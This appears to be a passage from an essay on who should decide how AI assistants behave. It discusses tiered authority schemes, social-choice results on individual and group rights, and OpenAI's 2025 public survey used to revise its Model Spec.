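Governments and organizations, as well as individual users, claim a say over how an assistant behaves. An early proposal by Kirk and colleagues ranks these claims in three tiers, and no policy in a lower tier may violate one in a higher tier. The top tier is the law, which forbids some content outright, such as incitement to genocide. The second tier is the limits that each organization sets for itself. One developer might let users have an assistant that tells "anti-woke" jokes, while another might permit only centrist positions. In the third tier, users can personalize whatever the first two leave open, such as the reading level of an answer.

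The proposal doesn't require everyone to agree about the middle tier, because organizations can draw different lines and users can choose among them. That is an advantage because few people have usually had a say in how models behave. Kirk and colleagues note that earlier models typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people and call the result the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

Three tiers leave out many of the groups that have a claim to decide. OpenAI's levels of authority place developers between the company and the user, and a school that builds a homework assistant on OpenAI's model would be a developer. The school may want the assistant to give hints instead of full solutions, while a pupil, Kit, may want the solutions. If both are decisive over Kit's setting, they are in the same position as Ivy and Jon, and the rule may have no option to select.

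The economist Peter Hammond studied when a society can respect both individual and group rights. The University of Warwick's *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights* summarizes his 1995 paper as finding that individual rights are generally compatible if they apply to independent parts of the social state and nobody cares how others use theirs. Otherwise they conflict, except in rare special cases. Group rights can also be compatible with individual rights if they apply to the independent parts that belong to each group's members. Hammond found this for both game forms and collective choice rules, with or without the Pareto principle.

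Personal settings meet the requirement of independent parts if every combination of settings is possible. Two schools with different pupils could each decide about their own pupils' assistants without conflict, as long as neither cared what the other did. But if one school wants to match the other's policy and the other wants to be different, they will end up in the same cycle as Ruth and Omar. Groups can also overlap. Kit belongs to a family as well as a school, and Kit's parents may want full solutions at home so that they can check the homework. If the school and the parents each had a right to decide, both rights would then apply to the same setting.

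A strict order of authority settles this kind of conflict. Each setting has a fixed ranking of the people and groups who may give instructions about it, and the assistant follows the highest-ranked one who gives an instruction, so each setting has exactly one value. If the school ranks above the parents and the parents above Kit, the assistant follows the school's policy and gives hints. If the school has no policy, it does what the parents want, and if they have no view either, it does what Kit wants.

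But the procedure would work equally well with the parents above the school, so its consistency doesn't favor either order. A strict order also ignores how much people care, so a mild preference at the school would override a strong one at home unless the school chose to leave the matter open.

Countries create a different problem, because no country ranks above another. Suppose Ruth and Omar work in different countries on a shared document. One country requires AI-written text to name the person who requested it, and the other forbids publishing that name. A company can give Ruth's and Omar's assistants different settings, but their document has only one text. OpenAI's rule that the later of two equally ranked messages takes precedence would be a strange way to choose between national laws.

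Even when the order is clear, someone has to work out which instructions apply. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that this often comes before balancing objectives. The system must first determine who authorizes an objective, whether it is a preference or a firm constraint, and whose interests count. If Kit asks for a full solution to a problem very like the one in the homework, knowing that the school ranks above Kit isn't enough to tell whether the school's rule covers the request.

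A strict order also doesn't resolve Ann and Ben's original conflict, because they control different switches and their instructions never contradict each other. Putting Ann above Ben would change the outcome only if it let her give instructions about his switch, and then the switch would no longer be his personal setting.

### OpenAI's public survey

In 2025 OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). All could read English, but they could explain their views in their native language. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer.

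For each prompt, participants ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to represent different opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o. It then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec, to compare the public's preferences with its own policy.

On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

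The 80% figure is a rough measure of support for the Spec. OpenAI chose subjects people were likely to disagree about, so agreement on everyday requests may be higher. But the model had learned from data about human preferences before it applied the Spec, and some of its agreement with participants may come from that training. The Spec can also be read in more than one way, so another model might have ranked the responses differently.

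OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read everything if there are many more participants.

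OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. Some proposals clarified the wording of existing principles, while others changed the principles. According to LLMBase, one adopted change removed an ambiguity about which political discourse the Spec permits. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes that affected higher levels of authority, so the public had least influence over the rules that users cannot override. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

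LLMBase reports that OpenAI did not adopt two changes that had substantial support among participants. OpenAI declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting. It deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults to do more research and product work.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for not simply following the rankings. Participants compared individual responses and weren't asked to weigh access to erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance. Tailored political messages may look harmless in a single conversation but still do damage when a campaign sends millions. These are reasons to overrule participants, but also to inform them better. If OpenAI's own preference prevails whenever it has one, the company is a dictator in Arrow's sense, even if it listens carefully to others. Users can limit that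 power by leaving for a competitor, but they still don't have a vote.

The survey also asked for a different kind of ranking from the one Suzumura and Yoshihara's first stage requires. Participants ranked responses, which are outcomes, and a person who ranks an explicit love scene last may still think other adults should be able to ask for one. To learn which behaviors people consider personal, a company would have to ask whether each should be a common rule, a default or a personal setting. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, and acknowledged that where they disagreed, no single default would satisfy everyone. It suggested that later work might define several defaults for people with different values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is investing in.

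A survey about menus would also have to include people who don't use the product. Ivy may never have opened ChatGPT, but she would still want a say in what Jon's assistant remembers about her.
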